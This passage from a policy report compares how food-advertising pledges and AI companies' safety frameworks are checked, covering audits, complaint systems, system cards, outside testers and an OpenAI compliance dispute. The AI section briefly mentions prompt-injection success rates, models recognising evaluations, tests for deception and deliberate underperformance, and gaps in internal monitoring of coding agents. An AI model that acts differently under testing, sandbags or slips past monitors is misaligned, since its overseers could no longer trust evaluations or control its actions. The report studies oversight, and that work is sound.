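Companies that made no pledge would also score well. About nine-tenths of their advertisements that young children saw in 2022 ran outside children's programmes, so they would score about 90 percent even if they advertised only sweets. This comparison is rough because it counts children's viewings rather than advertisements and uses a 35 percent threshold. Counting advertisements would probably raise the score, because an advertisement in an adult programme usually reaches fewer children.

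A separate check by the same staff is better evidence that signatories kept their pledges, because it covers only children's television. The staff used iSpot, a commercial service that tracks television advertisements, to examine eleven children's networks from January to July 2024. They found food advertising from only three signatories, and all of it met the criteria. The check excluded advertisers with fewer than 25 airings, so it could have missed small lapses, but anyone who subscribes to iSpot could repeat the check.

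Online advertising is harder to check. Range and Fentonmiller write that no single reliable source covers all online content aimed at children or shows who watches it. The staff instead visited more than 1,000 websites, games, apps and YouTube channels during the year.

The two lapses that Range and Fentonmiller describe became known because the companies reported them. Post had briefly advertised a cereal snack that was no longer on the approved list. Mondelez reported that the gaming platform Roblox had mistakenly shown a Sour Patch Kids advertisement to users of all ages. There may have been few other lapses to find, or occasional visits may rarely catch an advertisement that runs for a few days.

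Each company receives the data on its own failures, while the public receives the combined rate and the range. The programme has since updated its digital rules (BBB National Programs, *Companies Agree to Revisions to Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative*, 2026), so the 2024 results measure compliance with the earlier rules.

### Monitoring in Europe and worldwide

The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) launched the EU Pledge and reports on it every year. For 2024, WFA (2025) gives a compliance rate of 98.7 percent for television, which the consultancy Ebiquity calculated from advertising in six countries between January and March. The European Advertising Standards Alliance (EASA), which brings together national advertising self-regulators, reviewed websites, social media profiles and influencer posts.

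Neither review is an independent audit in the sense used here, because the industry chose and hired the reviewers. For example, the advertisers' federation and the pledge's own secretariat commissioned the website review in EASA's *2014 Monitoring Report EU Food Pledge Survey* (2022). That review also used the companies' own nutrition criteria. A website broke the pledge only if it promoted a specific product, the product failed those criteria, and the marketing was aimed primarily at children under 12, so a page that promoted a brand in general could not be counted as a violation.

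The academics who check EASA's method are not entirely separate from it. According to EASA's *2019 Monitoring Report EU Food Pledge Survey* (2022), the independent reviewer, Liselot Hudders, helped EASA and the pledge secretariat adapt that year's method.

Monitors with industry clients can still do careful work. The EU Pledge (2009) report, published two years after the pledge's launch, included annexes by the consultancies Accenture and PwC and a separate report by an independent reviewer. According to IFBA's *Release of the Accenture 2013 Compliance Monitoring Report on Global Advertising* (2014), Accenture used data from sources independent of the companies when it monitored IFBA's global pledge in 2013. It also chose the monitoring period after the companies had bought their advertising space, so they could not change their schedules in anticipation.

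Most of the published television rates are close to 100 percent. The table combines the American and EU results with others from IFBA's *Compliance reporting*:

| Pledge | Period | Monitor | Television rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 | BBB National Programs | 99.4% |
| EU | Early 2024 | Ebiquity | 98.7% |
| EU | 2021 | Ebiquity | 98.8% |
| IFBA, five countries | Early 2022 | Ebiquity | 91.3% |
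| Switzerland | 2020 | Media Focus | 99.2% |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | 2019 | Ipsos | 100% |
| Australia, both pledges | 2016 | External auditor | 99.25% |

IFBA's compliance rate for 2022 was 91.3 percent. Ebiquity reviewed about 1.9 million advertisements in Colombia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Africa, so roughly 164,000 failed. IFBA called the result consistent with earlier years, although its monitoring had previously found 97.6 percent compliance on television. A new policy had come into force on 1 January 2022, the first day of the monitoring period, and companies may have bought some of the advertising under the old one, so it is unclear whether their behaviour had got worse.

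Compliance rates are also lower when a reviewer has to judge the content. In the EU in 2024, EASA found problems with 4 of 42 company websites, 5 of 152 social media profiles and 14 of 115 influencer posts. Twelve of the 14 posts raised possible conflicts with general advertising codes, and only two appealed primarily to children. The results have no direct consequences, such as investigations by national self-regulators, and the details are confidential, so the public can't find out whose websites failed.

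Readers can at least check the arithmetic where the counts appear beside the percentages, and two of the percentages look like typing errors. WFA reports one social media result as 98.86 percent, but two failures among 152 profiles give 98.68 percent. IFBA reports 94.49 percent for 57 European websites in 2021, but no whole number of failures gives that rate.

### Why both sets of results can be right

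Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein (2013), in *The impact of initiatives to limit the advertising of food and beverage products*, compared the industry's results with those from other sources. They searched for data on the advertising of less healthy food to children since voluntary codes and government rules were introduced. They found 21 scientific papers, four other reports from outside the industry and seven industry-sponsored reports.

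The industry's reports showed that companies kept to their codes almost completely, while the scientific papers showed that children in several countries still saw a lot of advertising for unhealthy food. Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein point out that both could be accurate. The industry's monitors measured compliance with the codes, while the scientists measured children's exposure or the advertising broadcast when children were likely to be watching, usually with outside criteria.

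The two groups had used different data, countries and definitions of unhealthy food, which left room for doubt. The EU Pledge's 2024 results remove most of those differences. Ebiquity measured compliance and exposure in the same countries during the same three months, using the pledge's own nutrition criteria for both. It found that 98.7 percent of the television advertising complied, and that the average child under 13 saw 1.05 advertisements a day from the member companies, 0.88 of them for products that failed the criteria.

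Of the companies' advertisements that children saw, 84 percent were for food the companies had agreed not to advertise to children. At that rate, a child would see about 320 such advertisements a year. Nearly all of them complied with the rules, presumably because they ran in programmes with a mostly adult audience.

WFA emphasises that less than one such advertisement a day is a fairly low level. That is reasonable, and children saw far fewer than the average person of any age, who saw 3.30. But the mix of products was almost the same. Of the advertisements that the whole population saw, 88 percent were for products that failed the criteria. So in early 2024 the pledge was doing little to make the food advertising that children saw on television healthier than everyone else's. It may have reduced the amount, but confirming that would require a comparison from before the pledge.

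IFBA also cites a 21-day Nielsen study from October 2021 of online advertising in twelve countries, which found that 1.45 percent of the advertisements served to children under 12 were for foods high in fat, sugar or salt. This measures more than compliance, because it counts advertisements whether or not a pledge covers them. But the figure is a share of all advertising, including for toys and games, so it doesn't show how much food advertising a child sees. A child who saw 200 online advertisements a day would see about three for unhealthy food.

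### Checking Australian companies' reports against the broadcasts

Outside researchers can also test compliance itself if they can get the records. *Compliance with children's television food advertising regulations in Australia* (Roberts, Pettigrew and colleagues, 2012) did this for the two Australian pledges and is a good model for checking what companies report about themselves.

The researchers first bought data on television food and drink advertising from a media monitoring company. The data covered the four main free channels in Australia's five largest cities, 24 hours a day, for September and October 2010, and included both the advertisements and the times they ran. Two of the researchers separately classified every advertisement by the food or drink it promoted and the selling techniques it used, then compared their answers and settled any disagreements.

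To know which advertisements the rules covered, the researchers also needed the schedule of C periods, the times each broadcaster nominates for children's viewing. Broadcasters file this schedule with the Australian regulator, but it was not public. The regulator needed every broadcaster's written permission to release it to the researchers, and did not know of anyone who had seen it before. Australia relied on complaints from the public to find breaches, but viewers had no practical way to know whether an advertisement had run in a C period.

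The auditors found 426 food and drink advertisements in C periods and counted 951 breaches. Of these, 332 were of the industry's voluntary codes and the rest were of mandatory standards. There were more breaches than advertisements because one airing could break several rules, and the voluntary and mandatory rules overlapped.

One advertisement accounted for 278 of the 332 breaches of the voluntary rules, or 84 percent. Simplot, a food manufacturer that had joined one of the pledges, advertised Birds Eye fish fingers with an animated pirate. The advertisement ran 139 times in C periods, and each airing broke two rules, one on the food and the message and the other on the use of popular characters.

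Counting each airing once gives a better idea of how well signatories kept their main promise, which restricted what food they could advertise to children and how. Roberts and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their tables contain most of what it needs. Three of the five heaviest advertisers had not signed either pledge, and they ran 183 of the 426 advertisements:

signatories' airings = at most 426 − 183 = 243

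airings that broke the main promise = 162

share in breach = at least 162 ÷ 243 ≈ 67 percent

Without the fish fingers, the share is at least 23 out of 104, or 22 percent. Both shares are far higher than any in the industry's reports, but the gap between them shows how much a compliance rate can depend on one company's behaviour.

An advertisement could breach the manufacturers' code even if the food was healthy, because the code also required a message encouraging a healthy lifestyle. The fast-food code accepted either a healthy food or such a message. However, Roberts and colleagues found that almost 83 percent of the food and drink advertised in C periods, by signatories and others, fell into the national dietary guide's "extras" category, outside the core food groups.

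The most useful part of the audit compares the advertisements that aired with the companies' own accounts. In the manufacturers' compliance report for 2010, Ferrero, Coca-Cola and Kraft said they had not advertised to children under 12. The auditors found eight advertisements for Ferrero products in C periods, and one each for Coca-Cola and Kraft. Honest mistakes could explain numbers this small. The industry's audit for 2016 attributed most of the problems it found to free extra airtime from broadcasters, late scheduling of films and last-minute programme changes.

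Simplot's case is harder to excuse. The company reported that its fish finger advertisement had sometimes run in C periods by accident, and claimed to have taken steps to prevent more. One booking might run in all five cities at once, so the 139 airings could have come from as few as 28 bookings, but that would still be one mistake every two days. Simplot disclosed the problem without showing in its report how large it was.

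The 2016 industry audit, which covered more than 145,000 hours of viewing, found 99.25 percent compliance. Australian companies may have improved a lot in six years, or the two results might differ mainly because the audits counted different things, as in the American example. Roberts and colleagues chose two months that included both school terms and holidays, but that period was too short to show seasonal changes.

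### Complaints in New Zealand

Some countries depend on the public to report breaches. New Zealand's Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry runs and pays for, has a code that forbids advertisers to target children with unhealthy food. *Food Advertising to Children in New Zealand* (Sing, Mackay and colleagues, 2020) examined every complaint about such food under this code from 2017 to 2019. There were 16, and the authority's Complaints Board decided that only one of the advertisements, a Coca-Cola billboard with Santa Claus on it, targeted children.

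Under the code, the board considers whether the product appeals to children, whether the presentation appeals to them, and whether they make up a significant part of the expected audience. In practice, an advertisement had to meet all three conditions. The board set the audience threshold at 25 percent, and failure to meet it was the most common reason for rejecting a complaint. In nearly every case, the board accepted that the marketing techniques, such as emojis and sports stars, appealed to children.

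One case shows how narrow the test could be. A bus shelter advertisement showed a schoolboy with a packet of teddy bear biscuits in his lunchbox. The board upheld a complaint about it, but an appeal board reversed the decision because it considered the advertisement aimed at parents. That is plausible, since parents buy the biscuits, but many children would also have seen the advertisement while waiting for a bus.

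Complaining also takes a lot of effort. The person complaining has to supply the time, date and channel of a broadcast, and work out whether the food counts as unhealthy under a government classification that sometimes depends on serving size. If they win under the children's code, the advertiser only has to remove the advertisement they saw, which could be a single poster at a bus stop. Advertisers removed the advertisement before a ruling in two of the 16 cases and settled part of a third, so the board made no decision on those points to guide later cases.

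The system has some strengths. The board publishes its decisions with reasons, which allowed Sing and colleagues to study them. Half of its ordinary members come from outside the industry, although the authority appoints them. Complaints also had some effect, since three of the advertisements that passed the children's code failed a more general code that requires advertising to be socially responsible.

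Sing and colleagues concluded that the system did not adequately protect children and that government rules should replace it. Part of that conclusion follows from their standard, which requires an independent body to administer the rules, and they acknowledge that any system of self-regulation will fall short of it. The 16 complaints are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many advertisements broke the code. The results do show that the number of successful complaints is a poor measure of compliance, because it depends on who complains, what they can prove and how the board interprets the rules.

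Complaint counts need the same caution in other countries. Range and Fentonmiller note that the American programme received no complaints in 2024, but this is weak evidence of compliance because few American parents are likely to know the 30 percent rule. In Australia, one person's complaint led to all nine cases that the advertising board considered under the two pledges in 2016. Canada's current industry code combines complaints with preclearance, the review of advertisements before they run, according to Ad Standards' *Responsible Advertising of Food and Beverage Products to Children* (2025). Ad Standards administers both.

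### What made the audits possible

Conditions that had little to do with the food pledges made them easier to audit. Television advertisements are public, so companies could not hide them or change them after they aired. Commercial firms already recorded the advertisements and measured their audiences, because advertisers needed to know what they were paying for. Researchers could buy the same data without a food company's permission.

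Outside auditors could also judge the food by standards that food companies did not control, as Kunkel, Potvin Kent, Jensen and their colleagues did. Someone outside the food industry had to pay for the data and the months spent classifying advertisements.

Each of these conditions has limits. Commercial data can be expensive, and the supplier decides how much detail to sell. The Australian audit also needed a schedule that was not for sale, and would have been much weaker if one large broadcaster had refused to release it. Even the industry's own monitors have no complete record of online marketing.

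Hiring an outside firm meets only some of these needs. In *Responsible Marketing* (2024), ATNi, a non-profit that rates food companies, asks them to commission independent auditors who cover a wide range of media in every market. The EU Pledge's television check falls short of that standard on coverage because it covers six countries for three months of the year. Even a company that met the standard in full would choose its own auditor and could keep the detailed results private.

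An audit of any company's promise needs:

1. **A checkable promise.** Two people who read it separately should agree on most cases. "Targeting children" failed this test in New Zealand.
2. **A full record of what the company did.** It should come from a source that the company doesn't control, and include the cases that went well, since a rate needs a denominator.
3. **The facts that decide what is in scope.** In Australia, this was the unpublished schedule of children's viewing times.
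4. **An outside standard.** The auditor should apply it as well as the company's own, and report the two results separately.
5. **A detailed report by the company.** "Occasions" can't be compared with a record, but a number of airings can.
6. **Independent money and the freedom to publish.** The company should not be able to choose the auditor, set the questions or hold back the answers.

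## How AI companies report on their own frameworks and what outside checks have found

Outsiders can usually check whether an AI company has published what it said it would, but they can seldom check whether it has kept its other promises. Food auditors could buy television data, but nobody sells a comparable record of an AI company's tests and safeguards, so most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

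Even that evidence is incomplete. A study of sixteen companies' 2023 promises to the White House found that the average company had published enough to show it had met about half of them. In 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, but whether it had done so depended on a judgement OpenAI had made internally.

### What the companies publish

A developer usually publishes a system card, also called a model card, with each major new model. The card describes the tests the developer ran, the results and the safeguards added. Some developers also publish longer documents, such as Anthropic's risk reports and the reports Google DeepMind writes for new flagship models under its framework.

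The developer writes all of these. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute, in a survey for its 2026 index, that they have the final say over what their cards include about outside testers' findings.

It is not always clear who inside the company vouches for the result. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but leadership can override it. The institute's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement, and they found that xAI's framework names no decision-maker.

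California's law bars large developers from making misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so a false claim in a system card could now lead to a fine.

A reader can check whether a card exists, whether it covers the tests the framework promised, and whether its conclusions follow from its reported results. Outsiders can also attack the public model to test its safeguards. Citing developers' figures, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten attempts to hide malicious instructions in a model's input succeed about half the time. But a reader can't check how hard the developer tried to draw out dangerous abilities, who can copy the model's weights, or what the model does inside the company.

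The tested model may also differ from the one the public gets. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card did not mention them. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they released the version they tested. OpenAI's answer is unknown because the institute printed Google DeepMind's answer in OpenAI's column as well, apparently by mistake.

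A system card could report test results accurately and still understate a model's dangerous abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so such abilities could go undetected before release.

If a developer finds a model too dangerous to release, it may not publish a system card. The institute asked whether companies had a written policy of telling the authorities in that case. OpenAI said it had none. Google DeepMind said it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not dealt with. Z.ai, which has no framework, said its policy requires it to notify a regulator.

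### How complete the companies say their compliance is

The same survey asked each company how much of its safety framework it had put into practice:

| Company | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented |
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented |
| Meta | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | No framework published |

The other four companies in the index did not respond. The answer "substantially" meant that most of the policies and safeguards were operating. Companies that chose it were asked to say what was missing and when they would finish it, but the published answers from Anthropic and Meta include neither.

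Google DeepMind qualified its answer, saying it had implemented everything "required by the policy and the risks we have detected". The qualification is fair for an if-then framework, since a safeguard for a highly dangerous model isn't due until such a model exists. But it makes the answer depend on the company's own tests, because a risk it failed to detect would not count as a gap.

These answers don't reliably show which company does best. OpenAI gave the least complete answer of the four companies with a framework, yet the institute's reviewers praised it for the breadth of its testing and its use of outside testers. OpenAI may have read the question more strictly or answered more candidly. Food companies mostly report compliance rates close to 100 percent, and their reports contain few admissions of this kind.

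### One commitment, from the text to the evidence

The dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex gives a rare chance to follow a single commitment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. Nolan (2026) set out both positions in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the framework's High level for cyber risk, which triggers the disputed safeguards against misalignment. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing the model.

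OpenAI's defence relied on its reading of the framework, under which the safeguards applied only to models able to act alone for long periods. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report that accompanied the model, the same document it used to show it had followed the rule. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

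The last step is the hardest to check. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests that the model lacked this ability, and said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this conclusion. An outsider can read about the tests but can't tell whether the experts had good reasons to rely on them.

The Midas Project cited outside evidence that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason to doubt a negative result from indirect tests, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the ability in question, because even the best model could fall short of a high threshold.

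OpenAI has been more cautious about biological risks. In 2025, it was among the developers that added safeguards against them when tests were inconclusive. By that standard, OpenAI would also have added the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, because it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. OpenAI could reply that its framework did not require the same caution here, but that again depends on how one reads the text.

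Other statements in the system card are much easier to check. For example, OpenAI writes that users can decide for each project which websites the coding agent may visit, and anyone with an account can test this. But the claims that matter most for severe risks tend to concern things only the company can see.

The public has no ruling on the dispute. Nolan reported that California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. New Zealand's food complaints board had many weaknesses, but it at least published its decisions and the reasons for them.

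### The promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, and labeling AI-generated images and sound. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers used no leaks, journalism or outside analysis, and considered only evidence published by the end of 2024.

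| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53 percent. Adobe's printed score is lower than 50 percent but is probably a misprint for it, because the researchers' averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50. Apple made its commitments a year after the first group and had only about five months to publish anything.

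The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance partly to help companies meet such commitments. Membership may have helped, but these companies are also among the biggest AI developers, with the most staff to write documentation and the most models to document. Some of the promises also fitted the other companies badly, since several of them develop few models of their own and so have little to report about protecting model weights.

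Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Eleven got zero, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The company scores fit the lower figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google must have met one each, which makes 8 of 48 possible points, or about 17 percent.

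Companies have good reason to keep some security details private, since a full description could help a thief. But at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have said more without much risk.

Third-party reporting, which includes rewards for outsiders who find flaws, averaged 34 percent. Companies have less excuse for this low score because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it.

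Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92 percent. That figure is inflated because eight companies made no image or audio models and got the points automatically. The American food pledge's published compliance rate similarly counts late-night advertisements for sweets as compliant. The other eight companies averaged 84 percent, which was still the highest in the study.

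Every company had reported what its models could do, which most would have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

### Why disclosure is different from conduct

Like SaferAI's ratings, the White House scores depend on what companies write down. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say so would score zero for weight security, while one that publishes strict access rules and ignores them would get points. Apart from one commitment about public reporting, the companies had not promised to disclose what they were doing, so a low score does not show that a company broke a promise.

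A high score doesn't show that a company kept its word, either. Wang and colleagues credited companies for constructive steps even when other behaviour conflicted with those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

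The scoring was also difficult. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. If both had awarded points at random at the study's average rate, they would have agreed about half the time, so their result was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion and published a justification for every score.

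Much of the initial disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. A commitment to "advancing privacy", for example, could cover almost anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, and suggest that companies report on each one after six months. They also want companies to explain in these reports what they did differently because of the commitment. The researchers couldn't measure this themselves because they had no scores from before 2023.

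### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is more recent and covers more than disclosure. Seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas, using 37 indicators. The evidence included public documents, benchmark results, news reports and the companies' survey answers. The grades convert to points, with 4.0 for an A and 2.0 for a C:

| Developer | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment |
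|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The risk assessment grade comes closest to a compliance check because it covers tests that developers carried out, not tests they only promised. Even the leaders had large gaps, and none had run a human uplift trial on the model the index examined. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help, which tests the threat more directly than a biology quiz. The reviewers also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

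The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims in the index, such as companies' accounts of their tests, and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also let each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator and kept the individual grades confidential, so readers can examine the evidence but, unlike with the White House scores, can't trace how it led to a particular grade.

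Trackers of the 2024 Seoul commitments measure less. METR found that twelve of twenty signatories had published a framework, which was the easiest part of the promise to check. The index gives some credit for signing, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments of companies without frameworks as generic.

### Who gets to test the models

Many developers invite outsiders to test a model before its release. These testers can see much more than a reader of the system card, but the company decides whom to invite, which version they get and when. Four developers with frameworks described their arrangements in the institute's survey:

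| Developer | Outside testers named | Deepest access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US and British government institutes, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others | A version without safety training or filters | Testers, with OpenAI's approval for results from before the release |
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Testers, after Anthropic's review |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | A version without the filters relevant to the tester's field | Google DeepMind, in its own summary |
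| Meta | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Deloitte and Scale AI | A version without safety training or filters | Not stated |

Anthropic also referred the institute to its system cards for more on outside testing. Z.ai had commissioned none.

Outside testers usually work on one type of danger. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio examined biological abilities, Irregular examined cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for deception and deliberate poor performance on tests. This division suits each group's expertise, but it means that outsiders can examine a danger only if the company has invited someone to look for it. There may also be no tester who sees enough to judge whether the company followed its whole framework.

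Time and money limit the testers too. Two companies said the longest continuous access they had given anyone was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says the payments don't depend on their conclusions. OpenAI listed the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it, but did not list Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio. It also gives all testers free credits to run its models, which it doesn't consider a financial incentive.

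Good testing is expensive, and a ban on AI companies paying for it might leave only governments and charities able to do it. But a tester that hopes for more work has a reason to avoid upsetting the client, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Food companies chose and paid their monitors in much the same way. The government institutes are closer to independent auditors because they don't need the income, though they still depend on AI companies for access to models before release.

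The right to publish may matter more than payment. OpenAI lets testers publish freely about the public version of a model, but they need its approval to publish results from before the release. METR went through this process and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to OpenAI's review. That is reassuring about METR's report, but it doesn't show whether other testers dropped a finding because they expected an objection. Government institutes that test models also sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

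Most outside testing also concerns the public release, although a model may already be in wide use inside the company. OpenAI said outside testers had finished only after broad internal deployment, while one other company said its testers had finished before. OpenAI also said it was improving its internal safeguards and that a monitoring system reviewed the full conversations of its standard internal coding agents.

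In October 2026, METR found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI has since said it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this claim.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Outside testers need an AI developer's employees to tell them how its systems work and what went wrong, whereas food auditors could compare advertisements with nutrition labels without speaking to anyone at the company.

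In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, but it did not say what information was involved. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

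Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

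The public evidence can't settle which account is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including security details that could help someone steal a model, and an employee can mishandle them while doing useful safety work. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule about sensitive information while talking to evaluators.

The dismissals could affect outside checks either way. The researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may tell an evaluator less. A public rule on what staff may share with invited evaluators would reduce that risk without requiring OpenAI to discuss the individuals.

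There is also evidence that OpenAI still accepts outside evaluation. The following month it announced the programme that lets METR and three other groups examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The programme will be more useful if staff can answer the groups' questions freely.

### An expectation about compliance with frameworks

Developers will probably report that they keep almost all of their framework commitments, while independent raters find that a substantial share were broken or are too vague to judge. The annual audits that Illinois requires of large developers from 2028 will be the first strong test of this prediction, because they should reveal evidence that companies now keep private.

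Researchers should take the frameworks in force at the start of 2028 from at least four developers and divide each into separate commitments. Two raters would then use the audit reports and any other public information to independently rate each commitment as kept, broken, too vague to judge, or having no evidence available. If Illinois developers choose and pay their own auditors, the raters should treat the audits as evidence and reach their own conclusions.

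The measure would leave out commitments with no available evidence, so that secrecy alone doesn't count as a breach:

problem share = (broken + too vague) ÷ (kept + broken + too vague)

Suppose a framework contains 40 commitments and there is no evidence on 10 of them. Of the other 30, the raters find that the developer kept 24 and broke 2, and that 4 are too vague. The problem share is then (2 + 4) ÷ 30, or 20 percent.

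By the end of 2029, the problem share across all developers should be at least 20 percent, while the developers admit to breaking fewer than 5 percent of their commitments. A problem share below 10 percent would refute this prediction. So would developers admitting to breaking more than 10 percent of their commitments, because they would then be reporting much more candidly than the food companies did. Results in between would be inconclusive, as would a test in which the raters lacked evidence on more than half of the commitments.

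The raters need a strict rule for when a commitment is too vague to score. In the White House study, two careful researchers disagreed on almost a quarter of their scores. If every disagreement counted as a vague commitment, the prediction would probably come true whatever the companies did. A commitment should therefore count as too vague only if both raters independently say that no realistic evidence could show whether it was met. A third rater should decide the other disagreements.

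Researchers should also report broken and vague commitments separately. The checks of American children's television suggest that companies can keep a clear promise almost perfectly, so most of the problem share may come from vague wording, which would be a reason to rewrite the frameworks. A high share of broken commitments would be more serious, because developers would have failed to do things they had clearly promised and mostly not admitted it.

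## How companies revised their promises and what they did when a limit was reached

The main revisions of the American food pledge have all made it stricter, though usually by less than outside experts had asked for. AI developers have revised their frameworks in both directions. Anthropic narrowed its security promise eight days before it first applied that promise to a new model, and in 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not.

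But frameworks have also changed what companies do. When Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out that a model had reached a threshold, both added stronger safeguards. OpenAI also paused some work on its model until it had better security.

### The American pledge since 2006

At first, each company in the CFBAI could choose its own nutrition criteria, which drew criticism (UConn Rudd Center, 2017). In 2010 a White House task force asked the industry for uniform standards. It also suggested that the Federal Communications Commission reconsider its rules on commercial time in children's programmes if voluntary efforts achieved little.

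In April 2011 a working group from four federal agencies proposed government standards, which Congress had requested two years earlier. The standards would have been voluntary even in final form. In July the CFBAI announced uniform criteria for ten categories of food and drink, which signatories had to apply fully by the end of 2013.

In December 2011, Congress passed the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2012, which barred the Federal Trade Commission from spending money to complete the government's draft unless the working group first complied with an executive order on weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. The agencies never finished the draft.

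The industry's criteria were looser than the limits the agencies had proposed and Congress had blocked. In 2022, about half of the signatories' food and drink advertisements on children's programmes were still for products that failed those limits.

The programme tightened its nutrition limits again in 2020. It lowered its audience-share threshold from 35 to 30 percent some time between 2017 and 2024. In January 2023 it extended the pledge from children under 12 to children under 13 but, as Jensen and colleagues note, left the nutrition criteria alone. The changes went in the direction that experts had recommended, but not as far:

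| Issue | Expert advice | What the programme did |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Common standards in line with national dietary guidelines (2012) | Common standards written by the industry |
| Age | Cover children up to 14 (2015) or 17 (2012) | Moved from under 12 to under 13 |
| Audience share | Cover media with at least 25 percent children (2015) | Moved from 35 to 30 percent |

The 2012 advice came from the Institute of Medicine and the 2015 advice from a panel convened by Healthy Eating Research, a research programme funded by a health charity.

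### Criticism or the threat of regulation

Jensen and colleagues say the CFBAI improved its programme in response to criticism from public health experts. They also cite new dietary guidelines and a new federal food label as reasons for the 2020 limits. The UConn Rudd Center describes the 2011 criteria as a response to criticism too. But Jensen's team works at the Rudd Center and has long criticised the programme, so the two accounts are one group's interpretation, and the group may overestimate its own influence.

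In 2011 the industry announced its criteria less than three months after the government published its draft, which suggests that it wanted to avoid regulation. But more than a dozen companies probably needed longer than that to agree on limits for ten categories, so they may have started after the White House task force's request in 2010, or even earlier.

The companies also applied the new criteria after Congress had blocked the draft, though they could have delayed them if they had cared only about defeating it. They still faced the threat of regulation. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine said policymakers should consider mandatory standards if most companies had not adopted common ones within two years.

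The later revisions are harder to explain as a defence against regulation, because no comparable federal proposal preceded them. The companies may also have had to change little to meet them, since the typical cereal on the approved list contained almost as much sugar after the 2020 revision as before.

The two explanations overlap, since criticism is often what persuades politicians to threaten a law. Three kinds of evidence could help separate them:

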